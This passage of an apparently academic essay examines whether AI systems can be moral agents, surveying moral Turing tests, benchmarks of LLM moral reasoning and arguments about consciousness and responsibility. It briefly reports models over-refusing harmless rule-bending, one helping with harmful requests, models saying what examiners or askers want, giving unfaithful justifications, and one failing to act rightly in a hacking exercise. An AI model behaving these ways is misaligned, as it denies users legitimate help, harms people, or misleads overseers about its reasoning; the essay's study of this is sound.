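- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes its state, as something that learns does.

An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. Observers judge its behaviour by agreeing on a measure of its effects and a threshold for that measure. The agent is morally good if it always stays within the threshold, and evil if it does not.

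Suppose a hospital uses a program to filter its email. The program is interactive because it reads each message and either delivers or quarantines it. It is autonomous because every night, when no mail is arriving, it deletes the quarantined messages it classes as junk. It is adaptable because it changes how it sorts later messages when staff rescue a genuine one. The hospital will tolerate the loss of one genuine message in ten thousand. One month the filter loses far more than that, including a biopsy result, and a patient starts treatment eight weeks late. At the level of abstraction the staff use, the filter is an evil moral agent.

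The engineer who wrote the filter can see what the staff cannot, the fixed procedure by which it revises its sorting. At her level of abstraction, the filter is only following a rule and so is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency is relative to the level of abstraction in this way. They discuss a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses, which looks adaptable to someone who watches many games but not to someone who watches only one. This relativity is harder to accept when applied to people. If a neuroscientist discovered the exact rules by which brains learn, that would not show that her colleagues are not agents.

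The usual objection to the theory is that it addresses causing harm rather than being responsible for it. The filter deleted the biopsy result because of the words in the message, and the patient's illness had no bearing on what it did. It did not act for a moral reason, and nobody could sensibly hold it responsible. Floridi and Sanders partly agree, because they separate responsibility from what they call accountability. In their view, an agent is accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, even if it intended nothing, as a search-and-rescue dog is when it finds a missing child. They also suggest censuring artificial agents by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them, which engineers already do to faulty software as maintenance.

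Their concept is useful for describing harm that a program causes and that no person intended or foresaw. But it counts even a spam filter that learns from its mistakes as a moral agent, so it can't be the concept in dispute when people ask whether a machine could be a moral agent in the way an adult human is.

### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

John Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) relies on behaviour more cautiously. According to his ethical behaviourism, if a robot behaves roughly like a being widely agreed to have significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. If it responds to injury, company and neglect much as a dog does, for example, we should treat it about as well as we treat a dog. Danaher allows that moral status might depend on being able to suffer, rather than on behaviour itself. But he thinks behaviour is our evidence that anything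 can suffer, so it would be unfair to accept that evidence for dogs and reject it for robots.

Danaher made this argument about moral patients, and it is weaker when extended to moral agents. If we wrongly deny moral status to a being that can suffer, we may treat it cruelly, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence of that status. Accepting weaker evidence of agency, however, can misdirect blame. If a rail company's AI attendant injures a passenger, people who wrongly regard the attendant as a responsible agent may blame it instead of the company.

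We also have evidence other than behaviour. Dogs, for example, share ancestors with us and have similar nervous systems. Developers know roughly what they trained an LLM to do, and they can alter its internal states to see what happens, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors. Two systems might perform equally well even if one had learned to help people and the other had learned which answers its examiners liked. Someone who knew this would have a reason to treat them differently.

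Behdadi and Munthe would rather ask how far people should include machines in practices of responsibility, because they think the debate about what an artificial moral agent is has become stuck on rationality, free will and consciousness. They therefore avoid both the bolder claim and the search for evidence. A railway, for example, could ask whether passengers should rely on the attendant's promises, or whether the attendant or a manager should apologise to an injured passenger. It could start on these questions without a theory of the mind.

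How people should treat the machine attendant depends partly on its capacities. Reproaching it has little point unless reproach can bring it to see what it did wrong, and asking it to explain itself is useful only if the explanation has something to do with why it acted. Its behaviour is still much of the evidence for those capacities.

### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to judge machines by whether a questioner, exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine, could tell which was which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their Moral Turing Test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if questioners cannot identify it more often than by guessing.

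Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this test would favour machines that talk well over machines that act well, and that a machine might fail because it was noticeably better than people. So they also considered a comparative version, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed, and says which behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges do not choose it more often than the person. They worried that even this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly and we may want machines to do better.

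Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong basis for any such test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly without their noticing. It could also pass while behaving worse than it was able to. They wanted designers to verify their systems instead, by building transparent reasoning processes that let people predict how the system will act. This is a sensible demand for a robot whose planning program engineers can read. It is much harder to meet with an LLM, because its developers did not design its reasoning step by step.

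Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version of the test in 2024. They asked undergraduates and the LLM GPT-4 to explain why various acts were or were not wrong, and showed the answers to a representative sample of 299 American adults. Before learning that a computer had written some of the answers, the participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed, so GPT-4 passed something like the comparative version. The researchers then asked which answers came from a computer, and the participants did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original version. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their high quality.

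Another set of experiments, *A moral Turing test*, similarly found that people could tell human from machine justifications more often than chance, but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Typing errors, answer length and words like "I" all influenced their guesses. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they thought an AI had written it, regardless of who had actually written it. A developer could probably have improved GPT-4's result by telling it to write less and make an occasional spelling mistake, which would not have improved its moral capacities.

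### The facsimile problem

An even simpler doubt about GPT-4's high ratings is that the model may have been copying the way people reason about morality without doing any such reasoning. Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

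UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the paper's proposed tests. LLMs have been trained on the moral questions that psychologists use and on much commentary about the answers, so researchers need new questions that would mislead a model relying on familiar ones. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination in a family where a father ends up as a half-brother. A model relying on resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, although nobody has sex with a relative.

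Researchers should also ask the same question in different words and formats. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* similarly describes LLMs as brittle and inconsistent when moral values conflict. Finally, researchers should vary both the morally relevant and the morally irrelevant details of a case. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to your wife is usually wrong but usually acceptable when you are planning her surprise party, and its verdict should not depend on whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.

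That last test, like Schröder and colleagues' experiment with the elder's beard, is close to a direct test of reasons-responsiveness, at least in judgement. If a model changed its verdicts when the reasons changed, and only then, over a wide range of new cases, it would be hard to say what it lacked as a judge of such cases. A sceptic could still call it only a better copy, but nobody can write out in advance the answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might have it.

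Most evaluations have not tested for it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and all but one scored the model's verdicts. Three quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, and fewer than half asked the model to justify them. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Only one gave the model a raw stream of information and left it to find the morally relevant facts. The station attendant would have to do this constantly, because nobody tells it which passenger to look at.

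### Reasoning or rhetoric

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the justifications LLMs give. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. A child at stage 1 might say Heinz shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison. Someone at stage 4 appeals to the law and the need for social order. People at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles, for example that a life matters more than property.

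The researchers gave 13 LLMs six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem. They asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the answer a moral philosopher would give. Another LLM assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage. It placed 86 per cent at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20 per cent of people, and 10 per cent at stage 4, compared with about half of people.

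The form of the question did not significantly affect the models' stage of moral reasoning. The choice of dilemma had little effect, with the average stage ranging from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models engage in "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has taught them how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally produces it.

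Scoring at a high stage on every dilemma is weak evidence that a system is not reasoning. A professor of Kantian ethics would probably also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma, and that would not show that she can't reason. Kasat and colleagues say that a system that produces identical outputs for different inputs is not reasoning about the inputs. That is fair, but these responses were alike only in their stage, and two arguments at stage 5 can have nothing else in common. Nor does a machine have to acquire moral reasoning in the order that children do, and one that learned from books would be unlikely to start with the fear of punishment.

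A second, potentially more damaging finding is that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. If a model's stated reasons don't support its choice, they are unlikely to have produced it. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in Heinz's dilemma at almost any stage, so it isn't clear what makes a choice belong to stage 3. Justifications and choices were also strongly associated across all the models (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). A better test of whether a model's stated reason is the real one would be to remove that reason from the case and see whether its choice changes.

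### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to grade moral reasoning in detail, with 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. In others, the AI itself has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about the cases, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3, for something a response should certainly avoid, to +3, for something it should certainly include. An LLM judges which criteria a response meets.

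The benchmark does not reward any particular verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, both sides scored about the same. Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about integrating conflicting considerations. A model's scores were almost unrelated to its ability in mathematics or programming.

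Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores make the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good response might include, whereas the models had each written one response. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the same listing task for 100 cases and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models reproduced.

| Model | Score for an ordinary response | Share of the philosophers' criteria in the model's own list |
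|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers that each criterion should fit most good responses and not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule. When they rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

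Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 70 need not be bad. The strong arguments that experts wrote for the 30 cases, each about 500 words long, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even good human reasoning leaves out much of what the criteria require.

But the last two rows of the table complicate Zhu and Lazar's argument. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, yet its lists were almost as complete as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have the moral knowledge, but it could also mean that the task is easy. Anyone who always mentions the people affected, their consent, the long-term consequences and the alternatives will cover much of what a philosopher would say about almost any case. The rewritten criteria raise a similar doubt because they are more general, which makes them easier for a generic response to meet.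 GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, but the rewrites do not seem to have favoured either model, since every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

This is good evidence that LLMs know which considerations matter morally, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them in a particular case, which they did poorly on the original benchmark. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail in a messier situation, and that their results do not establish whether it judges for the right reasons.

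### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Some newer tests come closer to what Haas and colleagues asked for. In Kilov, Hendy and colleagues' *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people compared moral analyses by LLMs and humans without knowing which was which. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, reports that the judges rated the LLMs at least as highly, but that the LLMs did less well when the researchers buried the important facts in irrelevant detail. That study used only twelve cases. Lazar's group later built a set of 1,000 and found that capable models identified much the same morally relevant features with or without the distractions, while a very small model did badly. Lazar concludes that identifying these features is basically a solved problem for short written cases. He adds that whoever condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already noticed most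 of what matters.

The models were less good at responding to changes that should matter. In another of the group's studies, *Blind Refusal*, users asked for help getting round a rule. Sometimes the rule was unjust or absurd and breaking it would hurt nobody, and sometimes the model had a good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both situations. xAI's Grok was about as undiscriminating, but it erred towards helping, even with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did better. Lazar thinks the GPT models refused because post-training had made them too deferential to authority. If so, they may be able to recognise that a rule is absurd and still not treat this as a reason to help. By contrast, a model that refused everyone because it could not check their stories would be following a defensible policy.

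Lazar prefers to test for coherence, because an LLM can make up a justification for either side of a single case, but keeping up a pretence over thousands of related cases would be harder. His group wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each a little better than the last. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a million. The models ordered a ladder's statements correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. If a model values saving a hundred lives more than saving ten, it should choose saving a hundred more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, and a model without post-training scored 10 per cent.

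So post-training seems to produce something like a stable set of values, with gaps. Lazar suspects, but has not yet tested, that the gaps are widest on subjects unlike those covered in training. That would fit Graff's prediction that machines will go wrong in unfamiliar cases.

### Lu's argument from the best explanation

Passing all these tests would still not prove that a system was more than a mimic. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, replies that proof is the wrong standard. He thinks it would be reasonable to say that an AI system has an ethics of its own, and not just its designers' ethics, once it has three capacities:

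- Moral reasoning: it can work out which moral principles to follow, as well as applying principles that it has been given.
- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to the principles it has worked out.
- Moral reflection: it examines its principles and revises them when they conflict.

Lu defines all three by what they do, so a system could have them without feeling anything. He illustrates the threshold with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, few people thought it had any insight into chess, because fast search and its designers' rules explained its success. AlphaGo and its successors taught themselves new strategies for the board game Go, which professional players began to study and copy. Lu thinks the best explanation is that these programs have some real grasp of Go. Similarly, if a machine's moral behaviour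 were consistent and original, and people could learn from it, the best explanation might be that it has moral capacities. It would still be conceivable that the machine was a perfect mimic, but scientists do not usually rule out every conceivable alternative before accepting an explanation.

This principle is sound, and we could not attribute thoughts to one another without it. Lu tests it against the philosophical zombie, but a zombie would have all three capacities as he defines them. The mimic to worry about here is a system that talks like a moral reasoner but isn't organised like one.

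The comparison with Go is less convincing, because Go has winners. When AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake and won the game, the result was evidence that the move was good. If an AI proposed a strange new moral principle, no result would show whether it was an insight or an error. Philosophers might adopt it, but that could just mean it was persuasive, and GPT-4 was already persuasive in 2024. It would also be hard to show that the principle was original, because LLMs are trained on most of what people have written about ethics. By contrast, one of AlphaGo's successors learned without any human games, so it cannot have copied its strategies from people.

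Lu also applies his standard unevenly. He says that a system's capacities matter, not the process by which it works. Yet he denies that current LLMs can reason morally, partly because they predict the next piece of text, which is a fact about the process. Researchers could test whether an LLM can work out principles for itself and notice when they conflict.

Even if a system met Lu's threshold, he would not conclude that it was a moral agent. He leaves open whether moral agency and responsibility also require consciousness or some kind of freedom. His argument could therefore help show that a machine has certain moral capacities, but not that those capacities are sufficient for moral agency.

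### Which rivals to exclude first

The best explanation must be better than its rivals, and for LLMs several rivals are plausible. The model may have memorised the case, or one like it, from its training text. Or it may be responding more to the wording than to the meaning, as GPT-4o-mini was when it objected to shaving an elder. New cases and small changes to the text can test both explanations, which, on the results so far, seem to apply more often to weaker models than to strong ones.

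Another possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that a model gives whatever answer its reader will approve of. Human raters reward answers that sound thoughtful, and a model can learn to produce them whether or not it learns to think. Researchers could test for this by describing the same quarrel to a model many times, varying whether the person asking is the victim, the culprit or a stranger. If the verdict consistently shifted in favour of the person asking, the model would be responding to its reader rather than to the quarrel.

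A model might also write a justification that has nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models' written reasoning often failed to reflect what had led to their answers. People do this too, if Haidt is right, so researchers should not expect every justification to be accurate. But if a model writes that a promise settled the matter, and gives the same verdict when the promise is removed from the case, then the promise did not settle it.

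Finally, a model may identify the right action but not take it, as Claude Mythos 5 often did in the replayed hacking exercise. Researchers therefore need to observe what a system does during long tasks, when nobody has mentioned ethics and doing the right thing means giving something up.

When behaviour fits two explanations, an experiment inside the system may show which is right. Suppose researchers found the station attendant's internal representation of a stranger's distress and suppressed it without changing anything else. If the attendant then walked past a woman who was struggling to breathe, but still stopped for a man who had dropped his ticket, that would be good evidence that it normally stops for people in distress because they are in distress. If it still stopped for the woman, something else had been making it stop, such as a habit of approaching anyone sitting on the ground.

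## Must a moral agent be conscious?

Suppose the experiment shows that the attendant stops for people because they are in distress. It might still feel nothing when it stops. Many philosophers reject Premise 4 of the argument from replication, that whatever has the moral capacities is a moral agent. They think a being could reason and behave exactly as we do and still fail to be a moral agent because it lacked phenomenal consciousness.

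Philosophers often test the idea that a moral agent must be conscious on a philosophical zombie. For this debate, a zombie need only be a functional duplicate of a person, with states that have the same causes and effects as the person's but no experience at all. Suppose a woman empties her father's savings account. She hesitates because she knows he trusts her, tells herself he will never need the money, and cries when he finds out. Her zombie duplicate would hesitate, take the money and cry just as she did, but it would feel no shame. The question is whether the duplicate has done wrong.

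The zombie has certainly done harm, but a hurricane also does harm and is not a moral agent. In her thesis, Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be morally responsible for them. The zombie might act wrongly without being responsible for it. That would not be enough for the argument from replication, because a moral agent has to be capable of responsibility.

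Neil Levy argues that a zombie could be responsible. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

1. A zombie has no phenomenal consciousness.
2. It can nevertheless do anything that a person can do.
3. Some of the things people can do, such as deliberating and controlling themselves, are enough to make them morally responsible.
4. A zombie can therefore do enough to be morally responsible.
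5. So a being can be morally responsible without phenomenal consciousness.

Levy thinks responsibility requires only access consciousness, which means that information is available to a being for reasoning, memory and report. A zombie has access consciousness. But Madva objects that step 2 assumes what Levy needs to prove. A zombie can obviously empty a bank account, but it can apologise, forgive or care about anyone only if doing these things doesn't require feeling something.

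### Véliz's argument from sentience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like zombies in the tasks they take over from us. She focuses on sentience, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous, which means governing itself in response to reasons, and accountable, which means answering to others for how it treats them.
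2. Both require moral understanding, including an understanding of what it means to hurt someone.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like.
4. Only sentient beings know what pain is like.
5. Zombies and algorithms are not sentient.

It follows that neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

Véliz reaches premise 1 by going through eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. She thinks most of them are irrelevant to moral agency. For example, tornadoes move without human help but are not moral agents, and someone who imitates others instead of following her own convictions is still a moral agent. Véliz keeps only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons.

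Premise 3 is the controversial one. Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot, you tell it that this hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain. She accepts that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks we need some experience of pain and pleasure to use what she calls an "internal moral lab", in which we imagine how an action would feel to the people affected and may flinch at the thought of injuring them.

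She explains moral motivation in the same way. Like Hume, she holds that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. On her account, a being that feels nothing might have a list of values with a number beside each, but it would not value anything, so it could not act for moral reasons.

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, gives a similar argument about a robot carer. The robot might follow all the rules of good care without knowing why they are good. People know why, because they have felt how much rudeness and indifference can hurt. He adds that experience helps people correct the morality they inherit. A man brought up to think teasing is harmless may change his mind after his colleagues tease him for a year.

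Some of Véliz's other points are about how well machines perform. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but current LLMs often change course when a user argues with them. She also expects machines to pursue crude substitutes for morality, such as never making anyone cry, which would be a bad rule for a nurse giving vaccines. But a zombie makes no more mistakes of this kind than we do, so her case for requiring sentience has to rest on premise 3 and on her view of motivation.

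### Deliberation and the concept of wrongness

Himma writes in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that philosophers generally consider two capacities necessary and together sufficient for moral agency: the capacity to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong. This knowledge includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, and seeing which facts make a principle relevant. For example, someone who knows that murder is wrong must also see that the principle applies to pointing a loaded gun at a person's head and pulling the trigger.

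Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities presuppose consciousness, though neither is defined in terms of it. Semler lists him among those who hold that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. People experience much of their deliberation, but perhaps not all of it. A woman who lies awake wondering whether to report a colleague hears arguments in her head and feels uneasy, but she may then stop thinking about it, fall asleep, and wake up knowing what to do. A zombie would compare the same considerations and reach the same decision without experiencing anything. If Himma denies that this is deliberation, he needs to say what it lacks besides experience.

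He claims, more specifically, that it is irrational to praise or censure a being that cannot feel pride or shame. This argument concerns responsibility and does not depend on whether the being can deliberate.

Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler discusses, thinks we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we know when certain emotions are called for, and that knowing this requires having felt them. He compares a person without moral emotions to a blind woman who uses a device to learn the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she could not grasp why one colour is calming and another is not, because that depends on how the colours look. Likewise, he thinks someone who has never felt guilt or indignation could not fully grasp what it means for an act to be wrong.

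### Semler's reply, capacity by capacity

Semler argues that moral agency depends on four capacities, and that a being could have all of them without consciousness.

The first is intentional action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. A woman flying to Zurich takes her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this need not feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler repeats the objection that pleasure is an effect of getting what we want, and a cause is distinct from its effects. Intending to do something may amount to having a plan.

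A moral agent must also have moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. If you can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, you should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. She accepts that nobody could *fully* possess the concept of pain without having felt pain. But when your neighbour has toothache, you think about his pain without feeling it, and a zombie could do the same. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for a being to know its obligations. She replies to Rodogno that his blind woman does have the concept of red. The woman can learn that blue calms people, and even work out that red might suggest anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

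Semler thinks a being without feelings could still be reasons-responsive. People already learn about suffering in several ways, such as seeing someone wince or hearing from a friend that he is ill. A being without feelings would have to rely more on testimony, definitions and physical signs, but Semler thinks it matters only whether the being gets the information, not how. It must then count the information as a reason and be able to change its decision. For example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently if she learns that one has stolen from the other. Véliz has said that an agent must feel the pull of a reason, but Semler replies that people often decide well when they feel no pull or have conflicting feelings. Feelings can also mislead us, especially when our own interests are involved.

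The last capacity is moral understanding. Someone who consulted a moral rulebook might respond to every reason it listed without seeing why any of them mattered. Semler describes what this person lacks using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills thinks are necessary for understanding why something is so. The attendant's mistake can serve as an example. It was wrong to walk past the man having a stroke because he might have been seriously ill and checking would have taken only a moment.

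| Ability | What the attendant would do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A nurse explains that a stroke can look like drunkenness, and it sees why it should have checked. |
| Explain in its own words | It tells a new colleague that a man who can't stand may need a doctor, whatever he seems to have drunk. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Told only that a passenger may be seriously ill and that checking is quick, it concludes that walking past would be wrong. |
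| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Told that a small child is alone by the ticket machines, it concludes that it would be wrong to walk past her. |
| Give the right reasons for the conclusion | Asked why it was wrong to leave the man, it says that he might have been ill, not that he might have complained. |
| Give the right reasons for a similar conclusion | Asked why it would be wrong to leave the child, it says that she might be lost and frightened. |

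Semler is right that none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness, because a philosophical zombie would have them all. The rulebook reader would probably fail the fourth test on any case the book did not cover. But in the last row the attendant mentions fear, which it may never have felt, and Véliz would say that it does not understand its own explanation. Hills's abilities cannot settle whether Véliz is right, since they are all abilities to reason and explain.

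### Knowing about pain and caring about it

Semler gives examples to show that we can understand experiences we have not had. A man can understand that it matters how women are treated at work. Mel, who has been sad, should not assume that she understands depression. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

These examples show that understanding an experience does not require having had it, and that having had a similar one may not be enough. They do not show that a being that has never experienced anything could understand suffering. We assume that something hurts the octopus, and we know what it is like to be hurt. Semler acknowledges that her claim is partly speculative, because everyone in her examples is conscious and no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why a little experience of pain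 should make such a difference. It is not obvious how having stubbed a toe would help anyone understand betrayal.

Understanding pain is also different from caring about it. Suppose the zombie standing on your foot steps off whether you complain or only wince, moves faster if you are barefoot, and would do the same even if nobody could reproach it. It then seems to respond to your pain, not just to your request. If it wants you not to be in pain, as an end in itself, it cares about your pain in the sense that the shortest list of moral capacities requires.

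Semler answers Véliz on motivation in a similar way. A being without feelings can still have desires, including the desire that other people do well. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If a person can help someone just because it is right, something other than pleasure can motivate moral action. Semler also suggests that an unfeeling agent might be less selfish than we are, because it would not enjoy satisfying selfish desires. That could be true of some machines, but not of a zombie, which is by definition exactly as selfish as the person it duplicates.

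Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's idea that citizens should act from principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. Someone committed to fair rules will keep following them when her interests change, unlike someone who obeys only while the rules benefit her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat this reliability, rather than a warm feeling towards justice, as the test of whether an agent acts from a principle, and they hold that a machine without sentience could have it.

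But reliability can't be the whole difference. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include a monitor that blocks forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could make a machine reliable. A thief whose sister is always there to stop him from stealing might be just as reliable, but he would not be acting from a commitment to honesty. A better test, which they also mention, is to look inside the machine and find out whether the principle is producing its choices. A zombie would pass that test whenever its human counterpart did.

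The natural explanation for why pain is bad is how it feels. A zombie could say this, but it would have to take our word for it, much as a man who has never been able to taste anything takes his guests' word that the soup is good. He can still want them to enjoy it and work hard to make sure they do. So Véliz has a good case that felt experience adds something to moral understanding, but not that a being without it cannot care.

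Consciousness also seems to matter more for understanding some wrongs than others. If you secretly read a friend's letters and reseal them, you wrong her even if she never finds out and feels no distress. A zombie could fully understand why that is wrong. It might understand cruelty less well, but people who poorly understand one kind of wrong can still be responsible for other kinds. A zombie torturer would be a harder case, because the victim's agony is most of what makes torture wrong.

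### Blame and apology

Semler expects some readers to object that she has described the wrong kind of agency, and that a moral agent must act consciously. She replies that they would have to explain why only conscious intentional actions count. They might also have to say that conscious people stop being moral agents whenever they act without experiencing what they do, as drivers often do when they brake. This second point is weak because, as Madva observes, the conditions for being a responsible agent differ from the conditions for being responsible for a particular act. A driver who brakes without noticing still has the capacity to feel.

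Madva's own objection to unfeeling agents comes from Peter Strawson's theory of responsibility. Strawson thought that holding people responsible is essentially a matter of what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Madva thinks these attitudes consist partly of feelings, so that a zombie could neither resent anyone nor feel hurt by anyone's resentment. Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade people who hold such emotion-centred theories.

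Two thought experiments are meant to illustrate the role of feeling. In the first, Zed is an ordinary man who has occasional bouts of "inzombia", during which he behaves normally but feels nothing. During one bout, he tearfully tells you that he is deeply sorry for something he did. When you later learn that he felt nothing, you may feel cheated and want him to say it again. Madva doubts that he apologised at all. In the second, Vera behaves like anyone else, but her feelings are inverted, so blame feels good to her and praise hurts. Madva's intuition is that she is less responsible for her wrongdoing than we would be.

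Zed's case supports the idea that an apology without remorse is defective, but it does not show that a being without feelings can't be responsible for what it does. If Zed spent one of his bouts carefully planning to steal your car, having felt nothing would be a poor excuse. A defender of Madva could say that Zed is responsible only because he can feel at other times. That may be right, but then we can't use his case to draw conclusions about a being that never feels. Vera's case is harder to judge because, as Madva admits, it is difficult to imagine how someone who enjoyed blame could have grown up to behave like everyone else.

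Bernáth gives a simpler example. You blame a woman for what she did to you. She agrees that it was wrong, says you have good reason to be angry, and promises to do better, but tells you that she feels neither shame nor guilt. He thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since telling her why her action was unacceptable would have been enough. This is a good reason to think that blame is usually meant to cause painful emotion, and for a similar reason it is hard to see how anyone could punish a being that cannot suffer. But if telling her was enough, she was able to recognise that her action was wrong and change her conduct, and on many theories that ability makes a person responsible.

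Most people seem to agree with Madva. In experiments that Joshua Shepherd published in 2015, participants read about humanoid machines that behaved just like people. They tended to say that a machine would be morally responsible for acting badly if it had conscious sensations, but not if it lacked them. This is evidence about how people ordinarily think of responsibility, though not about whether they are right.

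Bernáth also discusses a different argument for the responsibility of unconscious machines, which he finds in Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage. Hage claims that science leaves no room for conscious experience as such to affect what anyone does, so its absence makes no important difference between machines and people. On this view, we should hold machines responsible if doing so has good consequences, and Dennett adds that we have no reason to care about any further kind of responsibility. Bernáth objects that this argument uses science to dismiss one widely shared moral intuition and then relies on another that is more disputed. He also points out that we normally decide whether someone was responsible by looking at what happened before and during the act, not at how useful it would be to blame her. Semler's argument avoids both problems because it depends on what the agent can do.

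### Companies and their conscious members

Even if companies are moral agents, they may not show that an agent can lack consciousness, because their members are conscious. Bernáth finds it intuitively plausible that a group can be responsible only because its members are conscious. For this reason, Semler does not rely on companies and instead argues directly that an agent need not contain any consciousness.

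We can test this reply by imagining a company that gradually replaces its directors and staff with zombies but keeps the same policies, considers the same objections, and pays compensation when it does harm. Levy would say that the company is as responsible at the end as at the beginning. Madva would presumably say that at some point it stopped being a participant in moral life and became something for other people to manage. Each would be applying an existing view about individual zombies to the company, so the example gives neither of them a new reason for that view.

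If companies are moral agents, they show only that an agent need not have experiences of its own, provided that it has conscious parts. The station attendant has no conscious parts, so the example would not support counting it as a moral agent. A human supervisor could make its difficult decisions, but then the responsible agent might be the railway or the supervisor rather than the machine.

### The problem of other minds

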